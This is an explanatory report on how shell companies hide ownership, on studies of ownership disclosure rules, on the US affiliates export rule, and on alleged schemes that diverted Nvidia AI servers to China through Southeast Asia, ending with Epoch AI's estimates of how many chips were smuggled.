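A distributor of AI servers might receive an order from a company in Malaysia. The Malaysian register lists one shareholder, a company in the British Virgin Islands, which is owned by a partnership in a third jurisdiction. The partnership's manager is a nominee, someone who signs papers for a fee on another person's instructions. Even if every entry is accurate, each register covers only its own companies, so an investigator has to ask three governments in turn and may learn only the nominee's name. Forming a company is quick and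 cheap in many places, so by then the owner may have closed the Malaysian company and opened another.

Secretive companies attract people with something to hide. In *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022) cite an analysis of London homes whose owners were under investigation for corruption. The owners held more than 75% of these homes through companies from secretive offshore jurisdictions, although such companies own only 1.3% of London property. Investigators may look harder at offshore companies, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

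Shell companies also make it hard to enforce rules that depend on what a seller knows. A distributor may check a Malaysian company against the Entity List and find no match because the company is only six months old. The company has an address, a bank account and a director with a valid passport. An honest distributor would hold the same documents as one who suspects the company is a front and has decided not to ask, so prosecutors need evidence of what the seller was thinking, such as an incautious email. The same difficulty arises with real buyers, such as Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and whose Chinese connections American officials have investigated.

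### What company-formation agents asked for

Whoever set up a company is usually best placed to identify its owner. Corporate service providers, which include law firms, accountants and specialist agents, deal with the customer before the company exists. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects countries to ensure that authorities can trace a company to its real owner. In practice, this means the provider has to ask for proof of identity.

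In December 2009 Thai authorities found about 35 tonnes of North Korean weapons on a cargo plane in Bangkok. The plane was leased by a New Zealand shell company that a provider called GT Group had formed. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman investigated whether GT Group was typical.

The researchers and their assistants posed by email as customers who wanted a company without revealing who they were. According to Sharman's account in the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014), they used 21 invented identities. Some were ordinary consultants, and others had profiles that should have alarmed a provider, suggesting a corrupt official or a terrorist financier. The team sent 7,456 requests to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries, mostly in 2011 and 2012, and varied the wording at random. Differences in the answers to two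 versions should therefore come from the wording or from chance.

Findley and colleagues reported that 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a passport or similar document. About 22% did not ask for any identity document.

These percentages understate the problem because a customer needs only one lax provider. If 22% of replies require no documents and replies are independent, a customer who receives ten has a 92% chance of at least one such offer (1 − 0.78¹⁰). Halving that share to 11% would still leave a 69% chance. A government that improves the average provider will therefore do little to stop a patient customer, who can also look abroad.

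*Anonymous shell companies*, a journal article by Allred, Findley and colleagues that uses data on 1,639 firms in 176 countries, found that providers in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than those in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. OECD firms were also less compliant than firms in developing countries. Rich countries had spent years threatening havens with blacklists, and many havens responded by supervising their providers. The United States put much less pressure on its own. Collin and colleagues note that until 2021 nobody had to report a company's true owner when registering it there, and some states required less information than a library does for a card. Exporters may therefore be wrong to treat a Caribbean company in the ownership chain as riskier than a Delaware one.

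The team also randomised the wording of its requests. According to *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), the team's summary of a related article, hints of terrorism or mentions of the US tax authority reduced offers of anonymous companies. But they also reduced the number of providers who followed the rules by asking for documents, probably because many stopped replying. International standards assume that providers will ask riskier customers more questions, but these providers asked fewer. An offer to pay extra also reduced compliance. Allred and colleagues did find that haven firms responded to reminders about international law.

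Some providers that asked for no identification in their first email reply might have required a passport before taking payment. But the test was fairly easy to pass, because a provider that collected a nominee's genuine passport would have counted as compliant even though it had learned nothing about the owner.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020–21, bringing the total to more than 12,000 requests. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) compared the two rounds with a dataset of changes in each country's rules on secrecy and customer checks between 1990 and 2015. If written rules govern what providers do, providers in countries that tightened them should have asked customers for more information. The percentages above come from the first round, so they describe practice before most countries had ownership registers.

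A shell company also needs a bank account before it can pay for servers, so a bank has a chance to catch what the provider missed. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) applied the method to banks and other financial intermediaries. They asked for anonymous access to the financial system and varied their approach to test whether rules requiring banks to screen customers by risk work in practice. This matters to exporters, who may take a payment from a reputable bank as a sign that somebody has checked the buyer.

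### Registers of beneficial owners

A government can also make companies file their owners' names. In 2016 Britain opened a public register of people who control more than 25% of a company, and EU law later required member states to do something similar. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that opening these registers to the general public interfered too much with privacy, and several governments closed theirs. The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 created a register for officials that was closed to the public. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which left only foreign companies registered to do business there.

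The clearest measured effect comes from Scottish limited partnerships, a legal form that money launderers had used heavily. When Britain made the partnerships report their owners, new registrations fell by more than 70%, according to Brookings' *The impact of Treasury's pilot program*. An honest business had little reason to give up the form over one more filing, so most of the missing customers had probably wanted anonymity. The figure does not show where they went, and some may simply have chosen another kind of company. (Deposits in tax havens also fell when banks there had to report their owners.)

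A register of company owners is only as reliable as the checks on what people file. According to the Brookings article, when Luxembourg opened its register in 2019, it listed a one-year-old as the owner of a major coal company. Britain only began requiring directors and controlling owners to verify their identity in November 2025. Even an unverified register can help enforcement, because filing a false name is an offence and may be easier to prove than what a seller knew. But a distributor that needs to know now who owns a customer needs accurate entries that it is allowed to read, and few ownership chains have such entries for every company.

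### Two studies of the same house sales

Economists have tested ownership disclosure most thoroughly in the American housing market. Until 2016, a company could pay cash for a house and nobody had to identify its owner, because there was no mortgage lender to ask. In January 2016 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, ordered title insurers, which protect buyers against defects in ownership, to report the real owners of companies that paid cash for homes above $3 million in Manhattan or $1 million in Miami-Dade County. It gradually extended the orders to 22 counties and lowered the threshold to $300,000.

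In their 2018 summary on the website ProMarket, the economists Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala estimated that the dollar value of companies' weekly cash purchases of houses fell by 66% after the first orders took effect. Across the 17 states and Washington, DC, that they studied, this came to $45 billion a year, or about 7% of all house purchases. Prices at the top of the market in the affected counties also grew 4% to 5% less than expected over the following year. If these estimates were right, a modest reporting duty had driven out a large amount of anonymous money.

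Collin and colleagues used the same sales records, from the property company Zillow, and found that the orders had almost no effect. They compared counties under the orders with similar counties not yet under them. Company cash purchases fell by about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 12%. Purchases by individuals with mortgages, which the orders did not cover, fell by about as much. Only four of the 144 versions of the analysis gave a statistically significant result.

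The studies' findings conflict mainly because the researchers identified companies differently. Hundtofte and Rantala relied on a two-letter code in Zillow's data that marks the type of buyer, such as a company, trust or person, and dropped sales where the code was blank. Collin and colleagues found that it was blank for 46% of company buyers but less than 1% of individuals, and that blanks became much more common from 2016, just as the orders began.

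Suppose companies make 100 cash purchases every week from 2015 to 2017. If the code is blank for 10 of them in 2015 and 60 in 2017, a researcher who drops the blanks counts 90 and then 40. Purchases appear to fall by 56%, although no buyer has changed behaviour.

Collin and colleagues instead looked for words such as "LLC" or "Corporation" in buyers' names. They found about 4.5 million company purchases from 2015 to 2019, compared with 2.6 million using the code. They also reproduced the earlier study's drop in company purchases using its own method. They then extended the series to 2019 and found that purchases had returned to their old level, although the orders were still in force and covered more counties.

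Buyers probably did not leave the code blank to avoid the orders. Whoever assembled the data seems to have added the code, and the buyers' names still showed that they were companies. By 2020 the code was also blank for more than 70% of sellers, who had nothing to hide from these orders. Hundtofte and Rantala had noticed that purchases fell even in places without orders, and they attributed this to fear of further regulation. A fault in a national dataset would produce the same pattern and is the simpler explanation. The later study is more convincing, though its confidence interval does not rule out a modest fall.

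The orders may have had an effect in the first two counties, where purchases through newly formed companies fell by about 30% and purchases through companies from the secretive states of Delaware, Nevada and Wyoming fell by about half. But this is a sample of two, and ordinary mortgage purchases fell there as well. Buyers also did not crowd just below the reporting threshold, as they do below the $1 million at which New York's tax on expensive homes begins, and they did not switch to trusts, which the orders did not cover. People who feared the orders would probably have done one or the other.

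Collin and colleagues blame poor implementation. Title insurers filed 23,659 reports by August 2019, but Zillow's data show at least 26,415 sales that required one. FinCEN took three years to examine the first of 29 insurers for compliance. Insurers did not have to check that the person named in a report was the real owner. As of 2020, officials knew of no property seizure that resulted from the reports.

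Alternatively, too little dirty money may have been flowing into these homes for its departure to show in the totals. Collin and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because 37% of the reports involved someone whom a bank had already flagged as suspicious. That is weak evidence, as they partly concede, because banks flag many innocent customers to protect themselves. Even if the reports deterred no buyers, they may have helped investigators, and FinCEN's stated purpose was to gather information.

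Some evidence suggests that stricter duties on intermediaries can work. Collin and colleagues cite a study which found that limits on bringing cash into Singapore and tighter rules for estate agents there lowered the prices of homes bought by people linked to offshore shell companies.

FinCEN replaced the local orders with a nationwide rule, which took effect on 1 March 2026. A federal court in Texas struck it down on 19 March, ruling that FinCEN had exceeded its legal authority, according to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule Vacated Nationwide* (2026). FinCEN then suspended enforcement, the law firm Davis Polk reported. The United States has retreated from disclosure for both companies and the houses they buy.

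### The 50% rule

In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies, which made sellers responsible for finding out who owns a buyer. Until then, the restrictions had applied to a listed company and its branches, but not to a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed it too. A listed company could therefore form a new subsidiary abroad, and BIS had to find it and publish a rule to list it, by which time the company might have formed another. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that finding and listing these subsidiaries had taken substantial effort and that the old test could encourage such schemes.

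Under the new rule, the restrictions automatically cover any foreign company in which listed companies own at least 50%, directly or indirectly, alone or together. The Treasury had long used the same threshold for financial sanctions, so many exporters already had software and staff to apply it.

In BIS's own example, companies A and B are on the Entity List and C and D are not. A owns 35% of C and B owns 15%, so together they hold 50% and the restrictions cover C. C owns 50% of D, so the restrictions cover D as well. The 50% test applies separately at each level, and once C is restricted, its whole stake in D counts, even though A and B's economic interest in D is only 25% (0.5 × 0.5). If D owned half of another company, E, the restrictions would cover E too, although A and B's economic interest in it would be just 12.5%. Where A and B face different restrictions, the stricter ones apply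 to every company down the chain.

The 50% threshold also makes the rule easy to avoid without hiding ownership. If B sells one percentage point of C to an unlisted investor, the listed companies hold 49% and the rule no longer covers C or D. BIS treats a large minority stake, or shared directors, as a warning sign that calls for more checks, but such a stake does not trigger the licence requirement by itself. Kharon, a company that sells ownership data to exporters, points out that control without ownership does not trigger it either. The rule also does not cover a listed company's unlisted parent, which can go on buying. BIS kept the power to list any of these companies individually, and it invited comments on whether 50% was too high.

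The larger change was in the seller's liability. BIS warned that exporters had a duty to find out who owned their customers, and that they could be liable for a shipment to a covered company even if they didn't know its owner. If a seller learns that a listed company owns part of a buyer but cannot establish how much, it has to determine the share, find an exception or apply for a licence. Sellers therefore no longer gain by not asking, but they have no new way to find out. If the Malaysian buyer's real owner were a listed company hiding behind a nominee, a distributor could do everything a reasonable firm would do and still break the law. That may be justified for chips that could train a military AI model, but it is harder to defend for ordinary electronics, which the Entity List also covers. BIS expected the Entity List change to bring in only about 170 extra licence applications a year,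 so it presumably thought that most sellers would drop doubtful customers.

The rule would catch subsidiaries whose ownership is on record, of which there are probably many. It would add less for the most advanced chips, because the 2023 test already covers any company with an ultimate parent in China. For these chips, it would mainly add joint ventures that have no single parent and are exactly half owned by a listed Chinese company.

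Nobody has been able to measure the rule's effect, because it lasted only six weeks. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025), a Skadden client note, explains that BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. A year later BIS added the two-month extension. On the day the first suspension ended, China's commerce ministry announced that it would keep its own export controls on 16 American organisations suspended for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The two governments now bargain over the rule, which gives exporters little reason to invest in the ownership checks it requires.

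The rule will come back into force in January unless BIS acts again. Until then, BIS advises that selling to an unlisted subsidiary that acts as a front for its listed parent would probably still break the law. According to Kharon's summary of that guidance, BIS also wants sellers to check further when they know that goods are going to a listed company's affiliate, so a seller's duty once again depends on what it knows.

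## How AI servers reached China through Southeast Asia

A seller's duty to know its customer is hardest to meet when the customer looks like a genuine buyer. Since 2023, companies in Singapore, Malaysia and neighbouring countries have bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia processors, saying the processors were for their own use. Prosecutors and journalists have since traced some of them to China. Their evidence varies in strength. In the largest case, one defendant has admitted his part in court and another denies his, and some of the best-known numbers come only from press reports.

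### Who could have checked

Nvidia designs the processors and TSMC manufactures them. Server makers, such as Supermicro in California and Gigabyte in Taiwan, build them into servers, typically with eight processors each. They sell the servers to distributors, which resell them, or to cloud companies, which install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. In a diversion, a broker finds a customer in China, and someone in the intermediary jurisdiction ships the servers to that customer.

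Several of these parties can check the buyer. Nvidia reviews prospective customers. The server maker asks who the end user will be, and its compliance staff can hold an order or audit the buyer afterwards. BIS can inspect the machines after delivery if the local government agrees. Local customs officers can see goods leaving but may have no legal reason to stop them. All of these checks end once the servers are in China.

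### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder and board member who ran business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Prosecutors allege that the servers then went to buyers in China without a licence.

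Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, which is the figure most people quote. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went there, but give no total. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers went to China.

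Supermicro's approval process, the first check, depended on who the end user was, and the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly supplied false records naming Company-1 as the end user. As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

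Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that by then the real servers had gone to China and the defendants had replaced them with thousands of non-working replicas. The defendants allegedly used some of the replicas again when the Commerce Department inspected in December. The Justice Department does not say whether the replicas deceived the inspectors. The indictment came three months after the inspection.

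If the allegations are true, the compliance staff saw that something needed explaining but lacked the power to overrule a co-founder with a seat on the board. A compliance department that reported to someone outside sales might have solved that problem, but a longer questionnaire for buyers would not have.

The checks also came too late to stop the shipments, as the $510 million of servers had left three months before the audit and about seven months before the government's inspection. Inspections after delivery can expose a buyer and stop further orders, but they cannot recover servers that have already left.

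The auditors could also have asked the electricity supplier whether Company-1 had a grid connection large enough to run the servers it bought, without relying on a lease. Epoch AI estimates that the company bought about 80,000 processors, or 10,000 servers with eight each. Servers of this kind draw roughly 10 to 14 kilowatts each, so together they would need 100 to 140 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 100,000 American homes.

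Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the fourth count was obstruction of justice and that Liaw's trial has moved from November to March 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun may now become a witness, but his plea does not prove the case against the other two. Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the accused deceived the company too, and its independent directors have opened an investigation.

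### Megaspeed

In December 2026 prosecutors connected this case with the region's other large investigation, which concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023. Megaspeed rents out computing power for training AI models and became one of Nvidia's biggest customers. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, with at least 136,000 processors, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 processors.

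The gap of 50,000 processors is more than a third of the total and the main quantitative evidence against Megaspeed, but it could have an innocent explanation. The count would have missed servers in a warehouse, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not visit, as well as any that Megaspeed had lawfully resold within the region. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing processors went to China. The count also does not establish who was using the 86,000 processors Nvidia did find, since Megaspeed could have rented them to Chinese companies without moving them.

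Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed before accepting it as a customer. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, discussed the review under oath on 2 December 2026, in an interview that two House committees published five days later (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript*, 2026). He said the review had raised no red flags, although Megaspeed had no revenue and its ownership was unclear (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review*, 2026). He later backed a decision to stop selling to the company.

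New cloud companies often have no revenue, so a lack of revenue alone proves little. But a company without revenue needs someone else's money to buy billions of dollars of hardware, and the seller has good reason to ask whose. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, the 2023 ownership test would have required a licence for every sale of advanced chips to it. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found a web of beneficial owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China, but did not confirm those ties. Still, Nvidia's review apparently left open whether Megaspeed had a Chinese parent.

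The committees are also asking whether a personal interest affected Nvidia's handling of Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. The committees asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to engage with the US government about Megaspeed as a favour to her. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's majority wrote that summary, and nobody has established that the relationship changed any decision about a sale.

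American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal inquiry in November 2026, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). On 23 November BIS put the company and six related firms in the region on the Entity List, with a presumption that it would refuse licences. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diversion. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred.

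*Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reported that Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has announced an inventory audit to account for its restricted processors. It calls its activities "lawful business" and says Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

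Prosecutors went further than BIS on 8 December, when they unsealed a new version of the Supermicro indictment. It accuses a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, of conspiring with Liaw and Chang, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly coordinated shipments of Nvidia processors to China and used his own companies to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed and for customers in China, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026). The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls this the administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed facilitated smuggling, although Megaspeed is not a defendant.

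If the charge is true, a supplier that screened Shao's companies was at least two steps away from the real user. Even if it had discovered that Megaspeed was behind the order, it would have found a Singapore cloud company that Nvidia had approved. The charge does not show that Megaspeed was the unnamed Company-1. In April, Epoch AI thought they were different companies because press reports named other suppliers for Megaspeed.

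### False buyers, from Florida to Singapore

Other cases involve smaller quantities and simpler fronts. In Florida, prosecutors allege that Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li set up a fake property company in Tampa and used it to send Nvidia processors to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Prosecutors told the court that 400 A100s had gone to China between October 2024 and January 2025 (Gerut 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Because the A100 is an old chip, Epoch AI counts these as only 126 H100-equivalents. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 H200s.

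The front in this case was an American company. A supplier in the United States can sell to such a company without an export licence, because the goods have not yet left the country. The licence requirement applies when they are about to leave, and the authorities then rely largely on what the exporter declares.

Gerut also describes a case in which a seller's check worked. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which needed a licence for China. Prosecutors allege that English, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng disguised the destination with false end-user certificates and fake buyers in Thailand. One company's compliance controls stopped the order, and a second order, for 500 servers, also failed. The three were arrested or surrendered in March 2026. In messages that prosecutors put in the court file, Zheng allegedly told Kelly to delete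 references to China from a draft pitch because they would attract the US government's attention. When Kelly replied that other people had already seen those details, Zheng allegedly wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence against us".

Even an inspection by the manufacturer may not prevent diversion. Epoch AI cites a press report about a broker, "William", who was arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still lists the order, at 2,400 processors, among the diverted chips. This case rests only on journalists' interviews. If the account is right, the inspectors were checking the installation, which would not prevent the servers from being moved later.

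Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. Under this charge, the suppliers are the victims, and prosecutors have to prove that the men made a false statement in Singapore rather than that the servers were delivered to China. Singapore's government said at the time that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that it did not know for certain whether they had gone further.

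Epoch AI's list of cases includes about 5,600 processors worth $140 million under Li Ming, one of the three, and about 10,000 worth $250 million under Aperia, a Singapore cloud company. Tom's Hardware reported that Singapore charged another executive, a Chinese national, in November 2026 over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia processors. If each server had eight, the total would be about 7,300.

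Governments in other intermediary jurisdictions can use fraud law to punish someone for lying to a supplier, even if they do not want to be seen enforcing American policy against China. But this only works if the supplier asked the relevant question and got a false answer that prosecutors can produce in court.

### Servers traced from the Chinese end

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a system made by Gigabyte, the Taiwanese server maker, with 72 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell processors, was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Its reporters had found the system's serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later Gigabyte said it had traced the numbers to shipments it made to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte did not know how the equipment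 had got to Shanghai, and it declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

Gigabyte requires its customers to promise in writing not to divert its equipment, and it tells them not to rent the computing power to Chinese-backed entities. It said it would stop shipments if the Malaysian customer had broken the agreement. It also said it had probably sent that customer small quantities of additional equipment after the system that Bloomberg traced. Gigabyte could match a serial number to a customer within days, but it had no reason to do so until a journalist supplied the number.

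Server serial numbers may turn up in China because owners there have little reason to hide them. According to AsiaOne, Reuters found up to $270 million of AI computing equipment in Chinese central bank records of assets that companies linked to Alice Huang had used to raise financing, with much of it listed at one Shanghai data centre. Lenders want to know exactly which machines secure their loans, so such records could describe smuggled servers in more detail than any customs file. However, the records list what borrowers declared, and a borrower may have pledged machines it did not possess.

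C4ADS used trade data from Southeast Asia and Chinese government records to identify 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 on average. Epoch AI's figures for Li Ming imply a price of about $25,000 per H100, so an average shipment would be about ten processors.

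The Supermicro indictment alleges 38 times as much in three weeks as C4ADS counted. C4ADS included only chips that the documents named explicitly, so it would have missed any shipment whose papers concealed the contents, as prosecutors allege happened in the large cases. Its 50 shipments are best read as a sample of the small-scale trade whose papers named the goods. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

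The Chinese records show some of the final users. Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts with companies that lacked credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, which supports the concern behind the controls. But 56 chips are far too few to train a leading AI model, though C4ADS found them in only six months of records.

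### What the detected cases have in common

The firmest evidence comes from Sun's guilty plea and a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case as believed to have reached China. In the other cases, prosecutors, companies or journalists have established some links but not others.

| Case | Quantity | Admitted or confirmed | Charged or only reported |
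|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1; at least $510 million allegedly diverted to China | Sun's guilty plea | Charges against Liaw (who pleads not guilty), Chang and Shao |
| Megaspeed | At least 136,000 processors imported, about 86,000 found on site | The Entity List decision, based on risk | Prosecutors' allegation that Shao ordered on its behalf; the company denies wrongdoing |
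| Florida | 400 A100s | Two further attempts that law enforcement stopped | Prosecutors' account of the route through Thailand and Malaysia |
| Singapore | About 15,600 processors on Epoch AI's list; 917 servers in the later case | Servers sent on to Malaysia, according to the government | Fraud charges; any onward journey to China |
| Gigabyte | One system with 72 processors | Gigabyte's shipment to a Malaysian customer | The system's presence in Shanghai; how it got there |
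| C4ADS | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million | No court finding | C4ADS's reading of trade records |

In most of these cases the seller relied on evidence from the buyer or its allies, such as a statement of end use, a lease or a written assurance. More useful evidence came from counting the machines, as Nvidia did at Megaspeed's sites, and from documents drawn up for another purpose, such as Chinese records of the collateral borrowers had pledged. An auditor checking whether a data centre is real could therefore learn more from its landlord or electricity supplier than from another signed form.

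The court cases cannot show how often sellers' checks work, because a refused order rarely leads to a prosecution and nobody has published a count of refusals. If smugglers placed 100 orders, sellers refused 90, and investigators later uncovered five of the ten that got through, the court record would consist mostly of failures even though the checks had stopped nine attempts in ten. The failed Thai orders are a rare visible example of checks working.

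The cases also lean towards schemes with an American connection, because US prosecutors can most easily reach American companies, people on American soil and payments through New York. The Gigabyte system had a Taiwanese maker and a Malaysian buyer, and on 30 November Gigabyte said that neither American officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted it. Diversion whose only American connection is Nvidia's technology is probably much more common than the court files show.

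Prosecutions are also slow. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most investigations take years, so the charges known in late 2026 mostly concern shipments from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI notes that when a repeat smuggler is caught, the records can reveal several years of earlier shipments at once. A shortage of cases about 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that the new US licences, or anything else, had reduced smuggling.

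## How many AI chips were diverted

Court cases cover only the schemes that investigators have found, so any total has to include a guess about the rest. In the most detailed attempt, Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Nearly all of this smuggling is recent. In written testimony to Congress, the policy analyst Gregory Allen noted that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when BIS restricted the A800 and H800 and so gave Chinese companies more reason to smuggle. Industry sources told him that large operations were moving H100s by early 2024. Estimates grew as reports came in. An earlier Epoch AI article, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put the number of smuggled chips in the tens of thousands.

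For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI tried to count the same smuggled chips in two ways. One calculation starts from the chips that went missing from the legal supply chain outside China, and the other from the chips on sale to users inside China.

### Chips that went missing

The first calculation uses 12 cases from indictments and press reports, excluding attempts known to have failed. The smallest involves a college student with six chips. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of that.

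The conversion into H100-equivalents depends on assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers contained about 80,000 chips and assumes that half were B200s, a newer Nvidia model equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. This gives a total of 141,000 H100-equivalents. If all the chips had been H100s, the total would be about 80,000.

Epoch AI then adjusts the list in two directions. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, so it assumes that reports are typically 80% accurate (with a 90% range from 61% to 94%). And investigators miss many schemes, so it assumes that they have typically found about a quarter of what was diverted. With its more exact figure of 24.5%, the sum is:

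282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 920,000

The published median for this calculation is much lower, about 530,000, mainly because Epoch AI also discounts the two largest cases individually. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips missing at Megaspeed. Using the middle of each range reduces the list from 282,000 to about 191,000, and the same calculation then gives roughly 625,000. The rest of the difference comes from doubts about the smaller cases and from the method. Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input and calculates the total. The median of those totals usually differs from the result of multiplying the inputs' middle values.

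The hand calculation gives about 440,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, and about 810,000 if all of them did. Since April, Nvidia has said that it visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). That would remove the second-largest case from the list. But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses. It had also told officials that it visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Smugglers can also fool inspectors. According to a press investigation that Allen cites, smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

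Newer evidence suggests a smaller discount for Supermicro. Sun, the broker, has pleaded guilty. Grunewald also points out that the servers' reported buyer, a Bangkok firm called OBON, would have needed more than 100 megawatts to run them, while Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total. It is therefore unlikely that half of the servers stayed in Thailand.

### Chips on sale in China

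Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so the sellers advertise and talk to reporters. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI estimates total sales by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells.

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, or about 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through these vendors and that Chinese users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 145,000. The simulation tends to give a higher figure because a few very large vendors pull the average above the middle value. These vendors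 would sell about 8,000 chips if both inputs were at the bottom of their ranges and 1.8 million if both were at the top. Reporters can count vendors fairly well, but they depend on the vendors for sales volumes, and a vendor who wants customers has a reason to exaggerate.

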